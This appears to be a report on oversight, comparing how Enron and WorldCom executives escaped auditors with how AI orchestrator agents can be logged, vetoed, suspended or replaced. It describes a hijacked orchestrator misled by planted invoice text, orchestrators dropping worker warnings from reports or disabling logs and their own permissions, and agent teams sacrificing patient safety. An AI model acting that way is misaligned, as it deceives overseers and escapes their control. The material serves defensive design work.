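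Most of the misreported money was in line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls and data. In 1999 and 2000, the finance staff improperly released about $3.3 billion that the company had set aside for future bills, which made its costs look lower. When those reserves ran short, the staff began recording line costs as assets. This raised reported profit at once, because a company spreads the cost of an asset over several years instead of deducting it all immediately. By early 2002, they had recorded another $3.85 billion this way.

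Staff at WorldCom often made accounting entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on a spoken instruction or an email from a senior person, without the supporting documents that accountants normally need. Many of these staff were trained accountants, and some suspected that the entries were wrong. They told the investigators that they feared for their jobs, trusted Sullivan's reputation or saw no safe place to complain. The investigators learned of only two complaints to the personnel department about unethical accounting. Neither led to any action, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards.

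Internal audit, the department that checks a company's own records and procedures, should have given employees another way to raise concerns about the accounts. But it reported to Sullivan for many purposes, and they knew it. Apparently nobody took such concerns to the internal auditors before April 2002. One employee thought doing so would put his job at risk.

The reporting line also seems to have affected what the auditors chose to examine. They concentrated on how well operations ran and left the financial statements to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, mainly to avoid duplicating its work. One employee said the team also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard". In December 2001 the auditors received a chart that put $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total for the first nine months of that year. An audit manager asked what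 the money had paid for, but the investigators could not establish what answer he got. In their final report, the auditors listed only $174 million and explained in a footnote that they had left out line costs and some other items.

At WorldCom, an executive also kept internal auditors away from his own records. In July 2001, when Myers learned that they had begun to review line costs, he told the employee in charge of security for the accounting system not to let them see the area containing corporate adjustments. The employee complied. Other staff repeatedly refused Andersen access to the same computerised ledger, and Andersen did not tell the board's audit committee. The case shows that an executive can get an exemption by giving an order to the person who controls access, without asking anyone to change a policy. It is not exactly the same as an executive asking to be left out of security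 monitoring, and one company can't show how common such requests are.

The board was no better placed to see the entries. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against him, Sullivan had been a director since 1996 and presented the accounts to the other directors. The board saw capital spending of $1.79 billion for the third quarter of 2001, but the true figure, without the line costs, was $1.04 billion. In May 2002 an operations manager prepared a slide that separated the corporate spending from the rest, but Sullivan persuaded the chief operating officer not to show it to the board in that form.

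### How the auditors found the entries

In late May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending and widened it to include some of the accounting. On 29 May her team asked why several internal reports on this spending disagreed. An employee said part of the difference was "prepaid capacity", which had been about $800 million a quarter, but could not explain what it was.

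Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, then gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found the first suspicious one. He said such entries were easy to spot because they were huge, round numbers. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, was given full access to the accounting system that spring for another project, and he also found the entries within minutes.

Myers and Sullivan tried to slow the audit down. Myers suggested that there was little in capital spending to examine, and Sullivan asked the team to wait until the third quarter because he planned to "clean up" some items first. Cooper carried on, and on 17 June she and a colleague asked an employee who had made one of the entries what it was for. The employee didn't know, and her manager said he didn't either. They then asked Myers, who admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and would not create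 any.

Cooper had already taken the matter to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, and to the company's new outside auditor, KPMG. Both encouraged her to continue. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the committee for a few days, and Bobbitt refused. WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June, less than four weeks after the team first heard of prepaid capacity. The board fired Sullivan. *Report of Richard C. Breeden* later recommended an annual review of the finance chief, among other measures.

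The speed of the discovery makes it hard to blame the long delay on the reporting line alone. Cooper's department still reported partly to Sullivan when it exposed him. By then, however, the auditors had started to look at financial questions, they could see the ledger, and KPMG had replaced Andersen. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive who had demanded ever better results, had left in April. The reporting line probably discouraged employees from coming forward and made the auditors more cautious, but a determined auditor with access to the records and a supporter on the board could overcome it.

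Beresford and colleagues list other weaknesses. WorldCom had one internal auditor for every 3,111 employees, while other telecommunications companies had one for every 1,639. The audit committee met for only three to five hours a year. WorldCom's bankruptcy examiner, Thornburgh (2003), also reported a broad breakdown of internal controls and governance. He and the board's investigators coordinated their work, so his findings are not fully independent.

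### Why companies treat executives differently

Neither company's history proves that executives should face exactly the same monitoring as everyone else. Some of their work really is different.

A chief executive's inbox may contain advice from the company's lawyers. In many countries, legal privilege protects such advice from disclosure in court, but a company can weaken or lose that protection by sharing the advice too widely. If a monitoring team read the inbox, especially a team from an outside contractor, an opponent in a lawsuit might have grounds to argue that the advice was no longer confidential.

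Confidential deals raise a different problem. If a company is about to buy a competitor, anyone who reads the negotiators' messages could leak the plan or trade shares on it, so it is reasonable for the company to keep the number of readers small.

A junior security analyst who reads senior people's messages may learn about planned redundancies, a director's illness or what colleagues earn. The analyst may also find evidence against someone who can end the analyst's career. At WorldCom, even qualified accountants who suspected fraud mostly kept quiet, which suggests that a junior analyst might do the same. These are good reasons not to rely on junior staff to monitor executives, but they don't justify leaving executives unmonitored.

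These arguments all concern who should read sensitive material. They are much weaker as reasons for keeping no record, or for keeping one that nobody independent may see. Legal privilege would not have protected WorldCom's unsupported ledger entries merely because senior people ordered them, and there was no need to keep Fastow's earnings secret from the directors who had allowed him to earn them.

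Confidentiality can also spread beyond its original purpose. Beresford and colleagues accept it as a legitimate concern, but found that WorldCom's executives used it to hide the fraud from people who needed the information. When Cooper asked for a revenue report in 1999 for a project she was doing for the chief executive, Sullivan wrote to a colleague, "Do not give her the total picture". His instruction lacked the subject and end date that a real restriction on a sensitive deal would usually have.

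A practical objection to monitoring executives' messages is that people who know about it will talk somewhere else. WorldCom's senior managers did tell employees not to discuss certain items in email or in writing, but investigators still found plenty of revealing emails, including one in which a manager worried about how to "skirt the issue" when an employee asked questions. The false entries had to go into the ledger to change the reported profit, so for this kind of fraud, access to the accounts was more useful than access to email.

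### The pattern in both companies

The checks failed in much the same way at both companies, although Enron granted its exemption openly and WorldCom's executives took theirs without permission. In each case, the executive had power over the people who were supposed to check him. Enron's negotiators bargained with an executive who could affect their bonuses, and WorldCom's auditors reported partly to the executive whose accounts they might have questioned. The executive also supplied much of the information that the board used to judge him, so the directors could ask sensible questions and still get false answers.

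Approvals made matters worse because they looked like evidence. People at Enron often signed only because somebody else had, and staff at WorldCom often made ledger entries only because somebody senior had asked for them. Another signature would have helped little unless the new signer had looked at the deal or the documents behind it.

People inside both companies noticed problems well before the public did. McMahon raised his concern with Skilling, who was responsible for the arrangement but took no known action. Cooper took hers, along with the entries, to a director whom Sullivan could not overrule.

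## How organisations check executives and leave them in charge

A company needs executives who can sign contracts, set budgets and direct staff without asking permission each time. Enron and WorldCom showed what can happen when nobody independent looks at how executives use that freedom. Most of the rules regulators have written in response leave decisions with the executive, but give somebody else a duty to test them, a right to hear complaints about them or a turn at doing the executive's job.

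### Tests that don't depend on trust

An outside auditor examines whether a company's published accounts are materially correct. Two standards cover how auditors should deal with fraud. Many countries use International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240), whose latest revision, made in 2025, applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2026. The other, AS 2401, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

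Under both, the auditor must assume management might override the company's controls. The risk exists at every company, because executives can tell staff to bypass a control that otherwise works well. Even an auditor who knows and trusts the finance chief must still test journal entries, estimates and unusual transactions.

A journal entry is a change to the company's ledger. The auditor asks the people who prepare the accounts about anything odd, then selects entries to trace to their supporting documents. AS 2401 lists warning signs, including round numbers, rarely used accounts, entries by people who don't normally make them, and late entries with little explanation. The revised ISA 240 also requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, because an incomplete list could leave out a false entry.

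Estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, need a different test because there may be no document that proves them wrong. Five estimates that are each €100,000 too favourable may each be defensible, yet together they raise profit by €500,000. The auditor therefore checks whether the estimates tend to err in the same direction, and under AS 2401 also compares last year's important estimates with what happened. For a large transaction outside the company's normal business, the auditor asks what commercial purpose it served.

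Executives still write the accounts, choose the estimates and make the deals. An auditor who disagrees can ask for a correction, and can publish an unfavourable opinion if the company refuses, but can't alter the ledger.

The journal-entry test is well suited to WorldCom's fraud, because the false entries were large, round and undocumented. American auditors were not required to run this test until a new standard was issued in October 2002, four months after the fraud became public. Even if it had been required earlier, Arthur Andersen would have needed access to the ledger, which WorldCom's staff refused. Enron's hedges would probably have passed the test, because they had paperwork and the board's approval. To catch the problem, an auditor would have had to ask what the deals were for.

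These cases show that the tests can work, but not how often they do. In 2007 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found auditors who did not examine journal entries properly. In ACFE's 2024 fraud survey, outside auditors first detected only 3% of cases. That figure is a poor measure of the standards, since most of the cases in the survey were thefts too small to matter to a company's published accounts, and the survey can't count frauds that executives abandoned because they expected an audit.

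### A route around the finance chief

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after both scandals, changed who the outside auditor works for. Under section 301, a listed company's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles any disagreement between the auditor and management. Its members are directors who take no fees from the company except for serving on the board. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

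The same section requires the committee to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Executives keep control of the business and can argue their case to the committee, but they can no longer dismiss an auditor who disagrees with them.

The evidence is stronger for the complaints half of this rule. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2024 survey, more than three times as many as any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. The survey includes many organisations outside the Act, so it is better evidence for complaints routes in general than for this one. Section 301 covers the outside auditor but not internal audit, so it would not by itself have stopped Cynthia Cooper's internal audit department at WorldCom from reporting to the finance chief.

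Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers ethics-code waivers like the one Enron gave Andrew Fastow. A company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior finance officers and, if not, why not. It must also promptly disclose any waiver it gives them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules extend both requirements to the chief executive, give companies four business days to disclose a waiver, and treat a failure to act on a known breach as a waiver.

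A company may still have no code, or grant any waiver it is willing to announce. The rule therefore relies entirely on publicity, which works only if readers can understand the announcement. Enron's accounts did mention deals with partnerships run by a senior officer, but Powers and colleagues found the notes too obscure for investors to understand what was happening. The rule is more likely to deter a waiver that directors would be embarrassed to explain than one they believe in, as Enron's directors apparently believed in theirs.

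### Two weeks away from the desk

In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does their job. The absence has to last long enough for pending transactions to clear, so that the substitute sees how they end.

Each bank decides which positions are sensitive. The Federal Reserve told banks to consider people who can cause others to make transactions as well as those who make them, which includes executives who never use a payment system. It also told banks to cut off an employee's remote access during the required absence and stop colleagues from carrying out instructions the employee sends from home. The employee returns with the same authority. Small banks can rotate duties instead of requiring an absence.

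The reasoning is that a large embezzlement usually needs constant attention. The thief has to alter records and answer awkward questions, and a substitute who doesn't know about the scheme will do neither. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect hasn't been measured, and it fits some frauds better than others. WorldCom's finance staff made their worst entries around the end of each quarter, so two weeks away mid-quarter might have revealed nothing.

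### Cleared or excluded

A federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117, requires certain leaders of American companies that handle classified government information to hold a security clearance at the same level as the company's own. They include the senior official in charge, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. A company can't excuse its chief executive from investigation because of workload or seniority.

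Other officers and directors may not need a clearance if the company formally excludes them. The board does this by passing a resolution that names the person and records that he or she will not have access to secret information and cannot adversely affect the company's work on secret contracts. An excluded finance director can still run the company's finances.

The rule is useful because it requires every officer to be either cleared or excluded from access by a resolution. An inspector can confirm compliance by comparing a list of officers with the clearances and resolutions. It is much harder to establish whether the rule has prevented leaks, because a successful exclusion leaves no incident to count.

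### What insider-risk guides advise

System administrators, like executives, have unusual power. They may have little authority over people, but they can read every file and delete the logs. Guides to insider risk (the risk that people with authorised access will harm an organisation, deliberately or by accident) emphasise these "privileged users". An orchestrator resembles both executives and administrators because it gives orders and can reach many systems through its workers.

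*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents collected at Carnegie Mellon University. Gardner and colleagues state that management must not be exempt from an organisation's policies, and that the organisation should explain any exceptions to all staff. Their main reason is that staff who see managers ignoring a rule conclude that it doesn't matter, or that it applies only to people below management.

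One of Gardner and colleagues' cases supports a stronger reason. An executive at a shipping and storage company inflated the invoices charged to his department and kept part of the payments. He also paid an accomplice's firm for services it never provided. He had stolen more than $500,000 by the time a routine audit exposed him. Gardner and colleagues use the case to argue for background checks, because he had stolen from earlier employers. But the company may have known about his past, since he had claimed to have reformed, and the audit that caught him did not depend on anyone suspecting him.

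For administrators, the same guide recommends requiring two people for critical tasks and giving the administrator "no control over the auditing function". A small organisation with one administrator can give the logs to a manager or an outside reviewer. In another case, an administrator who feared redundancy planted code that would have wiped data from more than 70 servers, including a database that warned of dangerous drug interactions. When it failed to run on the planned day, she corrected the code. A second administrator found it while looking into a system error, so the discovery depended both on luck and on having more than one administrator.

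The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) covers US government departments that handle classified information. It requires every device with access to that information to run software that can record keystrokes and screens, and it calls for "an additional degree of monitoring" of privileged users. The staff who install this software are often privileged users themselves, so the guide advises against telling them what triggers an alert. They can keep the software running without that knowledge, which would show them how to evade it.

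The people who read the alerts could also misuse their position. Gardner and colleagues warn that members of a monitoring team might accuse someone falsely or hide a colleague's wrongdoing. In several government programmes described by the National Insider Threat Task Force, supervisors, peers or outside staff review the analysts' work. People unconnected with the programme separately review it as a whole, and sometimes two agencies agree to review each other's programmes.

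Financial firms seem less consistent about this. The *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024) from SIFMA, a US securities industry trade association, recommends regular independent reviews, with results reported to senior management and the board. About 70% of the firms in its survey update the board on their insider threat programme at least twice a year. But at just over half of the surveyed firms, internal auditors examine the programme only occasionally or as part of another audit. The boards of those firms may be hearing mostly from the people who run the programme.

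The guides offer much less help when the suspect is at the very top, because they treat executives mainly as sponsors and overseers. Gardner and colleagues found that a programme works best when it reports directly to the head of the organisation, which gives it access to data and cooperation from other departments. This arrangement suits almost every case except one in which the head is the suspect. In the government guide, the reviewers are independent of the programme, but the agency head chooses them.

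The *Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation (IRMPE)* (2021), a questionnaire from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has the same weakness. One question asks whether the established chain of command decides every case, with no alternative for a case about somebody in that chain. Another asks whether a founding document defines which parts of the organisation the programme covers. A company that openly left out its executives could apparently answer "yes", because the scope only has to be defined, not complete.

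SIFMA says that senior management must comply with all policies and that threats can arise at any level, but it names recent hires, contractors, paralegals, interns and temporary staff as the higher-risk groups. These groups may well cause more incidents. However, ACFE found that executives' frauds caused larger losses, which is a reason not to divide attention by the number of incidents alone.

### What carries over to an orchestrator

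The auditors' rule carries over most easily. Auditors don't skip a test because they trust the finance chief, and an orchestrator's good record or its model's reputation is no reason to skip one either. Software can also examine every instruction, whereas an auditor has to take a sample. The hard part is deciding what counts as unusual, because an orchestrator's behaviour may change with each new model, while a company's accounts follow conventions that auditors have known for decades.

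Investigators can copy an orchestrator, give the copy the same records and run the decision again. They could not do this with people, for example by rerunning Enron's board meeting without Fastow in the room. At the invoice company, an engineer could replay the Monday job without the note about the new bank account, then with the same note from a different sender, and see what changes.

A replay is still an imperfect reconstruction. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so the engineer needs to run the replay many times. The company must also have saved everything the orchestrator received, including workers' results and the contents of web pages that may since have changed. The copy must not have working tools, or the replay might send the payments again.

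A pause also causes little disruption. A bank loses a manager for two weeks, whereas an orchestrator can stop for a few minutes while another takes over, as long as its workers stop as well. The Federal Reserve's ban on instructions from home is the important detail, because orchestrators often leave summaries or memory files for whatever continues the job. If the file contains a false claim that the packaging supplier has changed banks, a substitute that relies on it will repeat the mistake, so the substitute needs the original invoices instead.

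If the substitute is a fresh copy of the same model, it might notice that planted text had misled the first copy, provided it doesn't read the same text. It is much less likely to notice an error the model makes whenever it sees this kind of invoice. For the same reason, two copies of one model don't serve the purpose of a two-person rule.

Excluding an orchestrator from information is simple to set up but easy to undo by accident. The company can deny it access to the payroll database, but a worker agent with access may include salaries in a report to the orchestrator. Colleagues of a director who is excluded from secret contracts can know not to discuss them with him, but a worker agent has to be told what to leave out, or software has to remove the information before it reaches the orchestrator.

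The threat of punishment or publicity doesn't restrain an orchestrator as it does an executive, because an orchestrator has no career, bonus or reputation to protect. It therefore lacks one of Fastow's motives, but it can still be hijacked or make honest mistakes, neither of which requires a motive. But a duty to disclose waivers could influence the people who grant them to an orchestrator, since those people have careers to protect.

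Complaints from subordinates are much less valuable as a check on an orchestrator than on an executive. WorldCom's accountants had their own professional training and could see that entries lacked documents. A worker agent usually sees one part of the job, and if it runs on the same model as the orchestrator, it may share the orchestrator's errors. Workers are in some ways better placed to complain than the accountants were, since they have no jobs to lose.

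A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1% of an orchestrator's orders are bad, and that a worker objects to 30% of bad orders and 5% of good ones. Each independent objection multiplies the odds that the order is bad by 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6. After k independent objections,

odds that the order is bad = (1 ÷ 99) × 6ᵏ.

One objection raises the probability from 1% to about 6%, and three independent objections raise it to about 69%. But if the three workers share a model and always react alike, their objections count as only one, and the probability stays at about 6%. Real workers probably fall between these extremes, because they receive different instructions and see different material.

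The workers' silence is also less reassuring when they tend to react alike. If each of the three workers has a 30% chance of objecting to a bad order and they judge independently, the chance that none of them objects is 0.7³, or about 34%. If they always react alike, it is 70%.

A company should still give workers a way to object that doesn't pass through the orchestrator, which could otherwise drop the objection from its report. But it should treat an objection as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding. If the records worker questions the packaging supplier's new account number, the company would learn little by asking two more copies of the same model and much more by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had, because the supplier knows its own account number.

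## Choosing checks that leave the orchestrator in charge

An orchestrator needs the authority to decide how a job gets done, so that its workers don't answer to two planners. It doesn't need to work unobserved or have the last word when somebody disagrees. The worry that a monitor would undermine the orchestrator's authority conflates these three things.

The orchestrator can plan and give orders while somebody watches, because logging its messages doesn't change the instructions it gives. It also doesn't need the final say on every decision. If the finance officer at the invoice company puts one change of bank account on hold, the orchestrator still plans the week's work and handles the other eleven invoices. The rules for executives rest on the same distinction between checking work and directing it, since an auditor can demand documents but can't alter the ledger.

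### Six powers a check can have

The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest. A company can give a monitor several of them, or different powers over different actions.

| Power | Failures it can reach | Delay it adds | How far it interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | None by itself, but investigators need it for all of them | Almost none | Not at all |
| Review afterwards | Dropped reports, unchecked work and harmful jobs split into harmless parts, though perhaps too late | None | Only through changes to later jobs |
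| Ask for reasons | Wrong instructions and unchecked work | Seconds, or longer if a person reads the answer | The orchestrator must support its decision but may keep it |
| Delay | Any failure that somebody notices during the wait | The length of the hold | It changes the timing of an action |
| Veto actions on a short fixed list | Wrong instructions and borrowed permissions, if they lead to a listed action | Seconds for a rule, hours for a person | It rules out a few actions and leaves the choice of alternative |
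| Suspend and replace | Any failure that somebody has noticed, including workers that keep running | Minutes to hours | The orchestrator loses the job |

A record is more useful if it includes how the orchestrator interpreted what it read. Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself, so that an investigator can find where a false belief began. At the invoice company, such a log might show that the orchestrator thought the note about the new account came from the supplier.

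A language model asked for reasons can write a convincing justification for a bad decision. When Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It is safer to ask for evidence that somebody else can check, such as the invoice page that shows the account number or the time of a phone call to the supplier.

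A well-designed form can prompt an agent to ask for missing information, without any monitor. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to submit the request on a form, the booking agent sees that the airport field is empty and asks which airport to use. An instruction to change a supplier's account could likewise include a field for who confirmed the new number. The orchestrator might enter a false name, but that would be easier to check than having no name at all.

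Delay is most useful for actions that become final at a known moment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, makes reversibility the main test of how to respond to a problem. A system that can undo a failed step may give the task to another agent, but it should stop or call a person if the step can't be undone and the stakes are high. By this test, a badly formatted report needs no hold, while a money transfer to a stranger needs one before the money leaves.

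A monitor with a veto could turn into a second planner, so the company should write the list of forbidden actions in advance and keep it short. Claude Code's default list has more than twenty rules, including bans on disabling logs and on changing the agent's own permissions. Those two belong on almost any orchestrator's list, because an agent that did either could switch off the other checks. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of a way around the rule, so the agent still chooses what to do next.

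A company can usually start by giving a check the weakest power that would have stopped the harm in time. Keeping a record is not enough for a bank transfer, but a clumsy plan calls for something much milder than suspending the orchestrator.

### Seven design choices

The powers above work only if the company sets them up so that the orchestrator can't weaken them.

One check is to keep **a log the orchestrator cannot edit**. The software that carries messages between agents should write the log, using a login that no agent has. Reid and colleagues also want a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, because three copies of one payments worker would otherwise look like a single agent in the log. This check needs the fewest resources and interferes with nothing, but the log accumulates sensitive data.

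Alerts should go to the principal. The orchestrator may receive them too, since it can often fix an honest mistake quickly, but it should never be the only recipient. People's attention limits how well this check works. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long approvals wait and how little time each one gets. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

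**The company, not the orchestrator, should choose the checker.** It should also decide what the checker sees and write the question it answers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that in long chains, each agent should monitor the agents it hired and send a signed report upwards. That makes sense when a subcontractor belongs to another company and the principal cannot inspect it. Within one company, it would mean relying mainly on the orchestrator's account of its own work. The paper adds that an outside party should certify each agent's monitoring.

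The same paper would let agents with a good reputation work with little intervention, but it acknowledges that an agent could earn one by accepting only easy tasks. If an orchestrator's reputation rests on results that it reports itself, an orchestrator that leaves out bad news will also look better than one that includes it.

**Permissions that narrow at each handoff.** A worker should get only the part of the orchestrator's authority that its task requires. To enforce this, software has to tell which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, leaves that comparison to the rules of each field. "Edit suppliers' phone numbers" is narrower than "edit supplier records". But neither "prepare payments up to €5,000" nor "prepare payments to existing suppliers" is narrower than the other, so a company has to combine the two limits or decide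 which one matters.

*Overlaying Governance* also describes permissions that apply only under a stated condition. For example, the payments worker could be allowed to pay a supplier only if the supplier's bank account has not changed in the past 30 days. Because conditions can change during a job, Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission at each sensitive action, not only at the start, and especially after a delay or a retry.

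**Comparing the final report with the original request.** Reid and colleagues recommend checking the system's final output against what the user asked for. For the invoice company, this would not be enough, because the officer asked for the week's invoices to be ready and the orchestrator reported that they were. Including the log in the comparison is the best defence against a report that leaves something out, because a program can then list every record that changed during the job and every warning that a worker gave.

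**Shutdown that reaches all workers.** An orchestrator should pass a stop signal on to its workers, but a crashed or hijacked one may not. The surrounding software therefore needs its own list of running workers and the ability to cancel their access. Reid and colleagues add time limits for workers and a cap on how many can run at once, which limit the damage if the signal fails. An abrupt stop can leave work unfinished, for example with only six of twelve transfers prepared, so each worker also needs a safe place to stop.

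**A route from workers to a human.** Objections that workers send directly to a human are easy to collect, and they can reveal wrong instructions and dropped warnings that no fixed rule covers. But workers have to notice the problems first, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests that they often don't.

### What helped teams of agents behave more safely

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams and tried several ways of making the teams safer. In each team, an orchestrator, which they call a project manager, divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight workers to code. In the basic team, the workers could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

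In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the lowest possible average to

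(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the safety score (the share of sepsis cases caught) measured which goal the agents put first as well as how good their program was.

Teams scored lower than single agents running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the underlying model's capability or from how that model behaves as a single agent.

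The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the orchestrator named one worker as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In another, it wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the job. The table gives the estimated percentage-point gain over the basic team across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
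|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead and the specification together were the most reliable arrangement. They more than closed the gap on the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of it on the news task. The lead alone worked very well on the sepsis task but, on average, did almost nothing for the recommender. The group chat had erratic effects, raising Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis task by 54 points but lowering Opus 4.6's by 3.

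Having agents critique each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every worker that it was personally responsible, or making workers report safety concerns to the orchestrator, also didn't help enough. The reporting result weakens the case for alerts that go no further than the orchestrator, but it doesn't prove that alerts to a human would work better, because a worker can report only what it has seen.

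Srinivasan and colleagues think that much of the gap between teams and single agents comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove the cause. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each worker more cautious about its own module.

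Two features of the coding tasks limit what a company can learn from them. The orchestrator chose the safety lead and wrote the specification, so a hijacked orchestrator could have compromised both. The safety lead could also rewrite any file, which gave it much more power than a veto would and risked making it a second planner.

A third set of tests came closer to independent checking. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten scenarios, from cutting waste at a car plant to getting around sanctions. The researchers gave an ethics lead authority over the team and placed it outside the chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, this lead alone raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. For most of the newer models, there was little gap between teams and single agents to begin with. A Claude model scored the proposals against criteria from Claude's constitution.

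The experiment is good evidence that somebody should be responsible for the whole result and able to test it, though all the models came from Anthropic. No agent in any team was hostile, so the experiment has little bearing on deliberate misconduct by an orchestrator.

### Replacing a leader by vote

If a company suspends an orchestrator in the middle of a job, something has to take over. Computer scientists solved a version of this problem for ordinary servers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a group of machines that keeps giving correct answers even when some of them have Byzantine failures, meaning that they behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending false messages.

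To survive f faulty machines, the group needs at least 3f + 1. Suppose it has n machines. The faulty ones may never reply, so the group must be able to act on n − f replies. But the missing machines may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies that did arrive could be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if

n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

Four machines can therefore survive one fault, and seven can survive two.

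One machine, the primary, leads the group. When a client sends a request, the primary gives it a number that fixes its place in the order and passes it to the others. The machines then exchange messages confirming which request they received under that number, and each waits for 2f + 1 matching confirmations before it acts. If the primary sends different requests to different machines under the same number, it can't get enough matching confirmations for more than one of them. Every machine then carries out the confirmed request and replies directly to the client, which accepts an answer once f + 1 machines have sent it, because at least one of those must be working correctly.

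Each of the other machines starts a timer when a request arrives. If the timer runs out before a machine can carry out the request, that machine stops following the leader and broadcasts a vote to replace it. The next leader takes over once it has votes from 2f + 1 machines, counting its own, so a single faulty machine can't depose a good leader. The role passes to the next machine in a fixed order, so faulty machines can lead at most f times in a row. The new leader must also show signed messages proving which requests were already under way, so it can't quietly drop them.

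Castro and Liskov used the method to build a file system that ran only 3% slower in normal use than a standard one without copies. Their software could not yet replace a leader, so the 3% doesn't include the time a handover takes.

Several parts of this design suit an orchestrator. A company can name the successor in advance, and the successor can start from signed records held by other agents rather than from the old orchestrator's summary. Workers can also send results directly to the principal, as the machines do, so that the orchestrator is not the principal's only source.

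The vote itself applies less well to agents. Castro and Liskov require machines that always produce the same result from the same starting point and instructions. Two good orchestrators can write different plans for the same twelve invoices, so a mismatch would not show that either was faulty. Each machine also receives the whole job, while a worker agent usually receives only one part.

A timer can catch a leader that stops or stalls, but the invoice company's orchestrator worked promptly. Castro and Liskov recognise the related problem that a faulty leader might send the same wrong value to everyone. They have the other machines check the value themselves using a fixed rule, but no such rule can establish from the invoice alone whether a supplier has changed banks.

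Language models also have trouble with the voting. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on one number that a member had proposed at the start. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of two Qwen3 models and 15.8% for the smaller. Merely mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added actual malicious agents, the groups usually failed by never finishing, and rarely agreed on a bad number.

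Those models had 8 and 14 billion parameters, so current frontier models may do much better. A company could also let ordinary software count the votes, so the agents wouldn't need to agree on when to stop. Other difficulties would remain. According to *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), several faulty leaders in a row force burdensome re-elections in one existing system. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a group may also accept the answer of a leader that is honest but weaker than the other agents.

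For most companies, a person or a fixed rule should suspend the orchestrator. Workers' objections could trigger a pause.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a monitor checks 200 harmless actions a day. At the 8.5% false-block rate of Anthropic's fast filter, it would wrongly stop

200 × 0.085 = 17 actions a day.

The filter and the slower second stage together have a rate of 0.4%, which would mean 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 false blocks a day, or about one. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take 4 minutes a day, compared with 85 for the filter alone. In Claude Code, most false blocks take none of a person's time, because the agent tries another way without asking anyone.

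The number of false alarms also affects how seriously people take the real ones. If one harmful action occurred alongside the 200 harmless ones, the fast filter would very likely stop it, given its 6.6% miss rate, but only about 5% of the day's blocks would be correct. The two stages together miss 17% of harmful actions, but about half of their blocks would be correct. Reviewers will probably be more willing to keep reading alerts if half of them are real than if only one in twenty is.

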